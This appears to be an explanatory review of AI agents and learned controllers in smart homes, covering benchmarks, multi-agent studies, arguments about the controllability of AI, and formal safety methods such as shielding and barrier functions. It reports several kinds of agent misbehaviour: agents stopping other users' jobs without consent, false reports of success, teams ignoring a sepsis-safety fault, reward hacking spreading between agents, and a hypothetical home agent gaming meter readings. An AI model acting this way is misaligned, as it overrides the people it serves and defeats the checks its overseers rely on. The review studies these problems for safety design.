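A single accuracy score can hide this problem. One small model acted on 87% of the requests to control missing devices. Another never sent a command, so it scored perfectly on the impossible requests but was useless. Someone choosing a model for a door lock needs to know both how often it carries out valid requests and how often it declines invalid ones.

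At its score of 99.1%, even the best model would make about one mistake every six days in a household that makes 20 requests a day. Everyday use may be easier than the test, in which a third of the requests were deliberately impossible.

In the live trial, a person judged 46 requests, counting each as successful if the requested effect occurred, nothing else changed and the agent's reply was true. With the cloud model doing everything, 25 of 26 direct requests and 15 of 20 automations succeeded. The model treated "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing. When the tester asked for the living-room lights to come on whenever the door opened, the model turned on every light in the house. The correct response was to report that the house had no door sensor. In the earlier test, the same model had never sent a command for a missing device.

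The model wrote correct code for two other automations, but they failed because a fault in the Wactorz software kept returning zero to programs that counted or averaged readings.

*I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, 2026) is a first-hand account from the technology news site Android Authority. Claude correctly described the state of a bedroom, including ceiling lights at about 52% brightness, then searched years of accumulated device records for leftovers and inconsistent names. Bhutani found the results much better than expected. Mistakes in such an audit can be caught early, because the owner can read the list before anything in the house changes. However, the connection also allowed Claude to switch devices and adjust the climate. In a poll on the page with 396 votes, 30% chose full access for an AI and 35% chose read-only access with safeguards.

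These installations belong to enthusiasts and researchers. Jung and colleagues describe mass-market systems such as Amazon Alexa as still centred largely on explicit spoken commands, which agents handle best.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Residents and neighbours may each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares groups of such agents with a single agent serving everyone. In the setting closest to a street of car chargers, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget, and each tells only their own agent which jobs matter. In one example, the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million and the group can use at most 400,000 tokens a minute. On the street of chargers, the budget corresponds to the energy available overnight, and the limit per minute corresponds to the transformer's rating.

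With Claude Opus 5, a single agent for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

Many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did.

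Separate agents also did worse than a single agent at booking clinic appointments, merging software changes and placing group orders. In the group orders, one person made a special request. The agent placing the order was sent this request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request had reached the model's working context by the time of purchase in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues then added a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when repeated with the check, compared with 46% when repeated without it.

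Adding a leader can also help. In the computing task, groups of four and eight agents outscored the single agent once an extra agent directed them and ranked jobs by value. Households on a street would have to agree on a leader and tell it their plans, including when they will be out.

The comparison with chargers is also limited because a neighbour's agent normally cannot stop someone else's charger, and a conventional charging program does not become idle when the group is large. The results apply more directly to a building where residents' agents share control of the same heating or the same supply.

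### Responsibility inside a team

A supplier might instead use separate agents for a home's heating, windows and locks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how dividing a task among agents affects safety. They asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating patients cost money, missing a case was fatal, and no program could meet both the safety and cost targets.

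With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap for the same model was only 3 points. A supplier therefore can't infer from one task how safely a team will handle another.

The sepsis teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did. When they found that it missed patients, they were also less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside each agent's assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their statistical analysis, it accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Naming one agent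 as safety lead and giving the whole team a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy.

The heater and the window described earlier failed in a similar way. Each rule worked as intended, but no rule kept the windows closed when the house was empty. A safety lead in a home would need responsibility for this and the authority to override the other agents. The study supports this conclusion only indirectly, because its agents wrote software instead of operating devices, and all of them ran on Claude models.

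### Shortcuts that spread

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents built on GPT-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

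Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Every agent in these networks followed the rules on the next problem, so the cheating did not always persist. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

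For this to happen among home agents, they would need a check they can game and a way to see one another's methods. Suppose a grid company pays homes for the drop in load between two meter readings. An agent could earn more by turning everything on just before the first reading. Agents in other houses would not normally see this trick, but a supplier could spread it by storing successful plans in a memory shared by all its customers' agents. Vaid tested only programming tasks, so nobody knows how readily home agents would copy such a plan.

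### Letting other software decide

Many designers propose that the model should only suggest commands, while separate software decides which ones run. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built such a system for business software. In a home, the same design would work roughly as follows:

1. The software offers the model only the actions that the current user may take. A guest's request can dim the lights but cannot unlock the front door.
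2. The model fills in a typed command, a form whose fields accept only certain values. The form for heating might require a room from a list and a temperature between 7 and 24 °C.
3. The software checks the command against the current state of the house before anything happens.
4. If two devices fit the request, the software asks the user which one to use.
5. Sensitive commands wait for a person's approval.
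6. The home's own control program sends the command to the device.

In Sohail and Haider's 25 trials, the system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action with these layers in place, but completed only 17 tasks with them switched off. The checks made the system more useful because their specific error messages led the model to a correct command, while vague errors led it to repeat itself or falsely report success. Seo and colleagues saw the same benefit from error messages when agents controlled simulated devices.

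Zero unsafe actions in 25 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The permission limits are stronger evidence of safety than this count, because ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes. They also help if someone tries to manipulate an assistant through text it reads, since no text can change permissions stored outside the model.

A typed command can be valid even when the model has chosen the wrong device. In the trials without the full system, two changes to the wrong record passed the business application's checks because the user had permission and the form was complete. Similarly, in the study by Kasnesis and colleagues, the 53 commands to real but unwanted devices would pass a check on device names. Catching such errors requires asking the user or using a model that declines when it should.

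A command to start a heater at two o'clock may be harmless when the agent schedules it but dangerous when it runs, so the software has to check it again at two. Checking one command at a time also misses harmful combinations, such as a running heater and an open window, and cannot prevent an overload when thousands of homes each send a permitted command at once. Preventing these problems requires limits on the state of the whole house or on the total load, which engineers can calculate.

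### The price in flexibility

An agent limited to typed commands can do only what someone has prepared for. Wactorz offers two standard forms of automation, one triggered by an event and one by a schedule, and lets the model write arbitrary Python code for anything else. A cautious owner could disable this code so that every automation consists of commands that software can check, but a resident could then no longer invent a rule such as "warn me if the cellar is getting damp faster than usual".

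The loss may be modest in practice. In the live trial, several requests that seemed to need new code matched a ready-made recipe, so the model didn't have to write any for them. Developers could add recipes as common requests appear, and let the model write its own code only for devices that can do little harm.

The case for bounded autonomy in critical systems is based more on engineering judgement than on long experience with agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four fields, including a lack of safety guarantees under changed conditions and too little use of formal verification and monitoring during operation. Mirto and colleagues recommend specifying explicitly what an agent may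 do on its own, but they present this as their interpretation of the literature, not as a measured result.

Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with whether an agent remains valid over time. A household depends on its agent remaining valid if the supplier updates the model every few months. Fixed permissions and typed commands would limit the agent in the same way after each update, although its choices within those limits could still change.

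## The argument that full control and prediction are impossible

Typed commands and fixed permissions restrict an agent, but some researchers doubt that anyone can fully control or predict a system with AI inside it. Ali Mohammad Saghiri, a computer scientist at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, argued this in "Cognitive Internet of Things: Challenges and Solutions", a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence-based Internet of Things Systems*, edited by Pal, De and Buyya (2022). A cognitive IoT system is one whose controllers imitate human mental processes such as perception, memory and reasoning. The argument has four steps:

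1. In many cases, people cannot control or predict AI.
2. Cognitive IoT systems use AI to make their decisions.
3. A system built on AI inherits AI's problems.
4. Cognitive IoT systems will therefore be neither predictable nor controllable.

For the first step, Saghiri cites research on controlling AI, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the difficulties that ambiguity and paradox cause. The conclusion is worded more strongly than the premises. The premises are that AI's control problem is unsolvable "in many cases" and that AI's difficulties "may" pass to IoT systems, but the conclusion is that those systems "will not be" predictable or controllable. This follows only if the AI in these devices is among the unsolvable cases and nothing else in the system can compensate for it.

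### Predicting something smarter than yourself

Saghiri, Vahidipour and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Challenges*, cite two papers by Roman Yampolskiy that defend the first step at length. The central proof in the earlier one, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), starts from the assumption that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart. By definition, nobody is as smart as a superintelligence, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

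The proof works only for a person without tools. An engineer who has a copy of a deterministic program, the same inputs and a fast enough computer can predict what the program will do by running the copy, without becoming any smarter. With a home agent, the harder part is getting the inputs, because they include messages and sensor readings that don't exist yet.

The proof is also about exact decisions. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know which moves their systems would make, but expected them to play to win, and the systems won. He accepts that statistical predictions about a superintelligence can be better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple grid-based programs whose details nobody can work out without running them. A coarser model still reproduced their large-scale behaviour.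 Similarly, the owner of the charger with the doubling delay, described earlier, can rely on a full car without knowing exactly when charging will start.

That charger also shows that a system can be unpredictable without being intelligent. Yampolskiy mentions a related possibility, an AI that is less capable than a person overall but searches among options that people find hard to examine. A program that picks 5,760 charging and heating settings a day for one street might be one example.

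### The hardest case and the ordinary ones

The later paper, *On Controllability of AI*, is the source of the four kinds of control described earlier. In it, Yampolskiy asks how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from "a superior form of intelligence". He takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also cover easier ones. If the hardest case has no solution, the easier ones may still have one. He leaves most of them for future work, though he describes the control of deterministic systems as theoretically solvable.

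One of his proofs uses the order "Disobey!" A system that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has also failed to follow an order, so no system can carry out every order a person can put into words. A charger that accepts only a power setting between 0 and 11 kW cannot receive such an order.

Other arguments in the paper apply to machines of any intelligence. A regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to counter the disturbances it faces, according to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one.

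However, how much a regulator has to model depends on what it regulates. A fuse has only two states, intact and blown, but it prevents a lasting overload on a circuit whatever program is running the appliances. It responds to the current, so it doesn't need to model what the program will do.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's observation that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect, because perfect regulation would leave it no errors to respond to. But the remaining error can be small. The half-degree heating rule described earlier kept a room within 2 °C of its target despite an open window.

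The passages most relevant to IoT are about interacting systems, not superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes a study of information technology according to which designers can control a single product but lose control once many products interact, as in automated financial trading. He also cites Foster and Young's proof that, in some strategic situations, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from their actions. Home agents that compete for transformer capacity could be in such a situation.

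These two arguments support Saghiri's first step better than the proof about superintelligence does, because a street full of ordinary controllers could meet their conditions. But a system that meets them can still behave within limits. Even the chaotic group of learning chargers described earlier stayed within a range that an engineer could plan for.

### From a thermostat to a frontier model

A learned thermostat model may be much simpler than the systems that Yampolskiy has in mind. Suppose training has produced this rule for how many degrees of heat to add per hour:

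heat = max(0, 0.1·(20 − outdoor temperature) + 0.5·(20 − indoor temperature))

An engineer can work out what this rule does for every possible reading. When it is 26 °C indoors, the second term is −3, so the rule still calls for heat if it is colder than −10 °C outside. At 27 °C indoors, the second term is −3.5, and the rule calls for heat only if it is colder than −15 °C outside. Tests in mild weather would miss these faulty calls for heat.

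A neural network has many more terms. If it consists of similar piecewise linear parts, a solver can still answer such questions exactly, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size.

A home agent built on one of the most capable language models available is closer in several ways to what Yampolskiy describes. Apress dates the volume containing Saghiri's chapter to January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so such agents did not yet run people's homes.

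An agent can be unpredictable to the person in charge of it without being smarter than everyone. If it writes a Python program for a new automation, a resident who cannot program can judge the program's stated aim but not its individual steps. This is a household version of what Yampolskiy calls Vinge's Principle, which holds that someone designing an agent more capable than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

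The agent can also do many more things than the thermostat rule, which produces one number that the heater can use only to heat. An agent with internet access might write code, send messages, order parts or change settings on other devices, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. A very capable model might even find a flaw in the software that checks its commands, something the thermostat rule cannot do.

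The model in an IoT system still differs in some ways from the self-improving system in Yampolskiy's hardest case. The owner of a locally stored model can keep it unchanged for years, and a supplier can cap the length of the model's answers and the number of commands it may send in an hour.

### What the mathematics rules out

The strongest results behind the first step come from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to build a troublesome program, D:

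1. D receives the text of any program and asks the algorithm whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If the algorithm predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If it predicts that D will run forever, D stops.

The algorithm is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

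For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever send the command "open the valve". To find out whether some program P stops, an engineer could write a new program that runs P with P's valve commands blocked and then sends "open the valve". The new program sends the command if P stops, and only then. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

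Yampolskiy quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm someone. The proof uses the same construction, with harming people in place of opening the valve.

A house also has temperatures and battery charges that change continuously between the controller's decisions. Engineers model this mixture of physics and logic as a hybrid automaton. It has modes, such as "heating" and "off", a rule in each mode for how the continuous quantities change, and conditions for moving to another mode. The main safety question, called reachability, is whether the system can ever get from its starting state to a bad one, such as one with frozen pipes.

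In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every hybrid automaton. This is true even when the only continuous quantities are ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause.

Such proofs use physical quantities as computer memory. For example, 1 kWh in a battery could represent 0, half a kWh could represent 1, a quarter could represent 2, and so on. Halving the charge adds one to the number, and doubling it subtracts one. With two such batteries and suitable modes, a system could carry out any computation, so an algorithm that always solved reachability would also solve the halting problem. A real battery could not store large numbers this way, because after 22 halvings it would hold less than one joule, and small losses would corrupt the stored number long before that.

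Gödel's theorem has a similar scope. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. The theorem does not prevent an engineer from proving a specific statement about a particular heater.

### Staying inside the provable cases

All these results concern a single method that would have to work for every program or every hybrid automaton. Engineers often prove that particular programs have certain properties without running them, as with the thermostat rule above. Rahwan and Cebrian, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI*, therefore go too far when they write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed that nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it.

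Designers can choose programs for which they can answer the questions. A feed-forward neural network, the usual kind in a small device, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Running a program on given inputs will also answer a question with a time limit, such as whether the program will open the valve within its next million steps.

Any device with a finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state if it receives no new input, so an algorithm can in principle tell which it will do. This may not help in practice, because a chip with only 2 kilobytes of memory has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible states, far too many to check one by one.

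Reachability can also be solved for some hybrid automata. Henzinger and colleagues gave an algorithm for those that meet two conditions. Each continuous quantity must change at a rate within a fixed range, independently of the others. When a change of mode alters that range, the quantity must restart from a known range of values.

An engineer can often find fixed ranges for how fast a real room cools and warms, though the room will not stay within them forever. Suppose a room loses 10% of its difference from the outdoor temperature every hour, its heater can add 3 °C an hour, and the outdoor temperature is between −5 and 5 °C. While the room is between 19 and 21 °C, it cools by 1.4 to 2.6 °C an hour with the heater off and warms by 0.4 to 1.6 °C an hour with the heater on. Any limit that holds for all rates in these ranges also holds for the real room.

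Yampolskiy accepts that designers do not have to deal with arbitrary programs, but doubts that this will help in practice. He estimates that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety, based on 100 people at a safety workshop and more than 10,000 at the conference that hosted it. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AI with general human-level abilities. He concludes that people would probably have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

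This treats a careless design as if it were an arbitrary one. Rice's theorem is about the set of all possible programs, but a particular program may be easy to check even if its developers ignored safety. The estimate is also about who builds general AI first, which matters little to a manufacturer deciding what to put in a thermostat.

Yampolskiy's point applies more strongly to language models. A company that sells a heating agent usually gets the model from a supplier that trained it to be capable, not to make its behaviour easy to prove. The company can choose a provable design for the software around the model, but not for the model itself. Whether making the surrounding software provable is enough depends on the third step of Saghiri's argument.

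### Whether a house inherits the problem

Saghiri's third step assumes that a problem in one component becomes a problem of the whole system. Suppose a learned model decides when to heat the room in the example above, but a simple switch turns the heater on if the room cools to 19 °C and off if it warms to 21 °C. The model cannot change the switch, which can take up to five minutes to act.

At 2.6 °C an hour, the room can cool by at most 0.22 °C in those five minutes. The heater is then on, and the room starts to warm. The temperature therefore never falls below 18.7 °C and, by a similar calculation, never rises above 21.2 °C.

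The calculation uses no information about the learned model, so the limits would be the same whether the actions came from a neural network, a frontier language model or a coin toss. The model's actions are unpredictable, but the room's temperature is unpredictable only between 18.7 and 21.2 °C.

A system can also fail to inherit the safety of its parts. The heater timer and the window rule described earlier were harmless separately but not together. A system can therefore be safer or more dangerous than its parts, depending on how they are connected. Saghiri's conclusion might be true of a particular house, but someone would have to show this from how the house's parts are connected, not just from the presence of AI.

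### What a defender can answer

A defender of the argument can reply that a limit holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. The heater in the example can keep the room at most 30 °C warmer than the air outdoors, so when it is −15 °C outside, the room settles at 15 °C even though the switch works perfectly. A broken heating element or an open window would also break the guarantee. An agent with access to the windows could break it too, since the calculation assumes that the model can affect the room only through the heater. These objections are serious, and they apply equally to a house controlled by a fixed timer. An engineer can reduce the problem by stating the assumptions and measuring whether they still hold.

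Restrictions also reduce performance. If the family goes away for a week when it is 0 °C outside, keeping the room at 12 °C would be enough to protect the pipes. Keeping it at 19 °C takes 58% more heat, but the switch prevents the learned model from lowering the temperature to 12 °C unless someone changes the limit.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy describes the same trade-off for AI in general and warns that designs without controls may outcompete those with them. A supplier might likewise loosen its limits to advertise lower heating bills. But Yampolskiy also writes that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could still be very useful and pose only limited risk. That comes close to accepting bounded control for systems less capable than a superintelligence.

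The defender's best reply is that even rare failures add up across many homes. Yampolskiy argues that every security system eventually fails. Suppose a temperature limit has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given home each year. A family would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of seeing a failure over 20 years in its house. Ten million such homes would have ten failures a year on average. If failures were independent, the chance of a year without any would be about 1 in 22,000.

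The average also does not show whether failures happen separately or all at once. If one software fault disabled the limit in all ten million homes together, but only once in a million years, the average would still be ten failures a year. Repair companies can handle ten cold houses in different towns, but ten million in the same week would be a national emergency. Shared software makes such a simultaneous failure possible, so a low failure rate in each home does not show that the whole group is safe.

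Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the annual rate is below one in a million, a supplier would need about three million home-years without a failure. With ten million customers, it could collect this evidence in under four months if customers reported every failure. It would have to start again after a significant software update.

This reply rules out a promise that nothing will ever go wrong, but not a promise that failures will stay below a stated rate. Yampolskiy writes that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake, but a household can accept a small risk of a cold bedroom. The argument is harder to dismiss for equipment that controls much of a national grid, where one shared fault could do damage that nobody can quickly repair.

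### Would a more human design help?

Saghiri argues that people could control and predict AI more easily if designers modelled it on human cognition and built in human safety and the meaning of human language. Otherwise, an AI might harm people simply because doing so improves its score on the objective its designers gave it.

He supports this proposal with general reasoning, without an experiment comparing a cognitive controller with a conventional one. But elsewhere in the same chapter, Saghiri lists unpredictability among the risks of systems modelled on people, and warns that machines that imitate people may also deceive and cheat. Saghiri and colleagues add that such machines might accidentally learn these habits from data people produced. Yampolskiy similarly argues that an AI with human values would be only as safe as a typical person.

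The proposal is also hard to test because the field has no agreed design. Saghiri cites a count of more than 80 cognitive architectures developed over 40 years and notes that no general framework covers all human mental abilities.

Some cognitive designs have a practical advantage because they store knowledge as rules that people can read. Saghiri's examples include a farming system built on interpretable rules. A farmer can check a rule such as "if the soil is dry and no rain is forecast, water for 20 minutes" more easily than the weights of a neural network. But an ordinary thermostat has the same advantage, since it comes from the readable rules and not from any likeness to human thought.

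## Automatic limits on what a controller may do

The switch that kept a room between 18.7 and 21.2 °C, whatever the learned model did, is a simple example of bounded control. Bounded control guarantees that a system stays within stated limits without specifying or predicting every action it takes within them. Many systems need a more complex mechanism, because intervening at the last moment can be too late.

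Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A fast car just short of the edge is still on the road, but no braking can save it. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which leaves out such doomed states. If f gives the next state, a set S of acceptable states is safe when

for every x in S, there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every possible disturbance w

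The learned controller may then do anything that keeps the system in S. Engineers can enforce this with the Simplex architecture, shielding or control barrier functions.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could install new control software on a running system without risking the equipment. It pairs the new controller, which nobody has fully checked, with a simple fallback controller that engineers understand well. A monitor decides which of them commands the actuators:

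1. At each check, the monitor reads the system's state.
2. It calculates whether the main controller could take the system out of the fallback controller's safe set before the next check.
3. If so, the monitor switches to the fallback controller.
4. Once the system is well inside the safe set again, the monitor switches back.

Suppose the water in a hot-water tank must not exceed 60 °C, and its heater can warm the water by at most 3 °C between checks. The fallback controller turns the heater off. At 57 °C or below, even full power can't heat the water past 60 °C before the next check, so the learned controller stays in control. Above 57 °C, the monitor switches to the fallback. It might wait until the water has cooled to 55 °C before switching back, so that the two controllers don't alternate at every check.

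The switching point is harder to find when the fallback must do more than turn something off. A drone's fallback controller might be able to level the aircraft from a 20° tilt but not from a 60° tilt. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function V(x), which measures how far the system is from its resting point and decreases at every step under the fallback controller. If every state with V(x) ≤ c is acceptable, those states form a safe set, because V can't rise above c while the fallback is running.

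Some designs restrict the controller in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a scheme in which crossing a threshold narrows the permitted actions, repeated crossings restore a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person's approval before the system acts. Designers must weigh missed dangers and late warnings against false alarms and the time people spend reviewing them when they set the thresholds.

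### Shielding

A shield lets the learned controller choose actions and blocks only those that could take the system out of the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate it on a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

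The shield comes from a calculation done in advance:

1. An engineer writes the limits in temporal logic, the notation used in model checking.
2. The engineer also writes a rough model of the tank, which has to include everything the real tank might do. The ranges for the flows are enough.
3. A program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve setting. For this tank, the game has 602 states.
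4. The program marks the states in which the tank has broken a limit. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the safe set.
5. During operation, the shield permits an action only if the next state will be in the safe set whatever the environment does.

For this tank, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres and leave no room for more. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could lower the level by 3 litres.

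A shield can either give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace a dangerous action after the controller chooses it. The first arrangement resembles the permission lists described earlier for language-model agents, except that a shield's list changes with the state of the tank. In the second, the controller can also rank actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

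Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a broken limit. The proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it also covers early training, when a learner tries many bad actions. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The shield must stay in place after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions that the shield has always corrected.

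The calculation took less than a second for the tank, but ten such tanks with a joint limit would have up to 602¹⁰ (about 6 × 10²⁷) combined states. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites later shields for controllers that see only part of the state, for delayed observations and for several agents at once.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function suits quantities that change smoothly, such as temperature or distance. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. For the tank with the 60 °C limit, h is the remaining margin:

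h = 60 − temperature

The controller may use up only a fraction γ of the margin in one step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

In continuous time, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −α·h for some positive α. Either way, a margin that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

Suppose the tank is at 58 °C, γ is 0.5, and the learned controller's action would warm it by 3 °C. The margin is 2 °C and can shrink by at most half, so the next temperature can be no higher than 59 °C. The safety filter therefore cuts the rise to 1 °C.

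| Tank temperature | Margin | Largest permitted rise | A proposed rise of 3 °C becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C | 3 °C |
| 54 °C | 6 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 58 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| 59 °C | 1 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C |

With several actuators, the filter looks for the set of commands that meets the condition and differs least from the proposed ones. For many models this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a small processor can solve quickly.

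The filter starts to reduce full power at 54 °C, earlier than the Simplex monitor intervenes, but the learned controller keeps partial control up to 60 °C.

The engineer still has to show that a permitted action always exists. If rooftop solar panels also heated the tank, it could keep warming with the electric heater off, and the filter would have no way to stop it.

### Twenty safe homes on an overloaded feeder

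Limiting each device separately does not guarantee that the group stays within a shared limit. If 20 homes each stay within 7 kW, they can together draw 140 kW from a feeder that can carry only 100 kW, and the cable can overheat even though every home's filter is working correctly.

A shared budget limits the sum instead. Giving each home a fixed 5 kW would be safe but wasteful. If only eight homes needed power, they would get 40 kW in total, although all eight could safely draw 7 kW each. A more flexible scheme guarantees each home 2 kW, or 40 kW in total, and lends out the other 60 kW. Twelve homes can then borrow 5 kW each and draw 7 kW, while the other eight draw 2 kW.

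The loans should expire automatically. If a home loses its connection, its limit falls back to 2 kW when the loan ends. The program that grants the loans must not lend the same power to another home before then, since a message cancelling a loan may never arrive. Sifakis describes controllers that manage shared computing resources similarly, reserving enough for critical services before optimising the rest.

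The scheme is an example of assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component promises something on condition that the others behave in a stated way:

- Each home assumes that every loan comes with an amount and an expiry time. It guarantees to draw no more than 2 kW plus any current loan.
- The lending program assumes that every home keeps this promise. It guarantees that current loans never total more than 60 kW.

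Together these promises keep the load within 100 kW, and nobody has to examine what any household's learned controller is doing. When a household buys a new controller, an engineer needs to recheck only that home's promise.

Contracts can fail if they depend on one another in a circle. Suppose two neighbours each promise to stay below 5 kW as long as the other does. If both draw 7 kW, neither has broken the promise. The promises bind both neighbours to stay below 5 kW if both start below it and each one's promise for the next step depends only on what the other has done so far.

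A contract could also have prevented the earlier accident with the heater and the window. If the heater's controller had guaranteed to keep the empty room below 26 °C on days when the outdoor temperature did not exceed 26 °C, the controller could not have triggered the window rule.

However, someone has to know which guarantees matter. Total power is an easy case because it is a single number. Sifakis wrote in 2018 that nobody had found a practical, automated way to infer a whole system's properties from those of its components. Mirto and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI agents, whose failures often come from interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users, so tests of each part are weak evidence about the whole.

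### Devices that react to each other

A budget limits a quantity, but it doesn't stop devices from driving each other into growing swings. The small-gain condition can rule such swings out. A component's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its reaction to the size of the change it reacts to. If every component in a loop is stable by itself and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable.

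Suppose a group of chargers changes its load by at most 0.8 kW for every cent the price moves, and the grid operator's pricing rule moves the price by at most 1.1 cents for every kW of load. The loop gain is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. A 10 kW disturbance returns as at most 8.8 kW, then 7.7 kW, and so on, which guarantees stability.

If the pricing rule moves the price by up to 1.4 cents per kW, the loop gain is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 and the guarantee is gone. The 10 kW could return as 11.2 kW and keep growing. It might also die out, because the condition takes no account of timing or of whether a reaction opposes the original change. If a higher load raises the price, a higher price lowers the load, and the chargers move only halfway to their new level at each step, the remaining deviation after one step is

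0.5 − 0.5 × 1.12 = −0.06

times the original, and the swing disappears almost at once. A designer who knows these details can prove stability in another way. One who knows only the gains should keep the pricing rule below 1.25 cents per kW.

A feeder needs a power limit even when the control loop is stable. With a loop gain of 0.88, a 10 kW disturbance and the reactions that follow it could in the worst case add up to 10/(1 − 0.88), or about 83 kW.

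### Proving limits for the learned controller itself

The methods so far treat the learned controller as an unknown, but engineers can sometimes prove that the controller itself respects a limit. In 2018 Sifakis considered this impossible for machine learning, because developers don't build learned components from requirements. For example, nobody can specify exactly how a dog looks different from a cat. This objection is weaker for a heating controller, because "never above 60 °C" is a precise requirement even if nobody used it in training.

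A common technique feeds a range of inputs through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a very small network has learned to request this temperature rise:

rise = 0.5 · max(0, 60 − temperature)

For temperatures between 55 and 60 °C, the rise is between 0 and 2.5 °C. Adding the two upper bounds gives a possible next temperature of 62.5 °C. This is a false alarm, because the largest rise occurs at the lowest temperature. Splitting the range into ten half-degree slices lowers the bound to 60.25 °C. An exact solver, which uses the same temperature in both terms, finds the true maximum of 60 °C.

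This result holds for any number of steps, because a tank that starts a step at or below 60 °C also ends it at or below 60 °C. Without such a safe set, an engineer has to track the ranges through the network and the physics at every step, and the ranges tend to widen each time.

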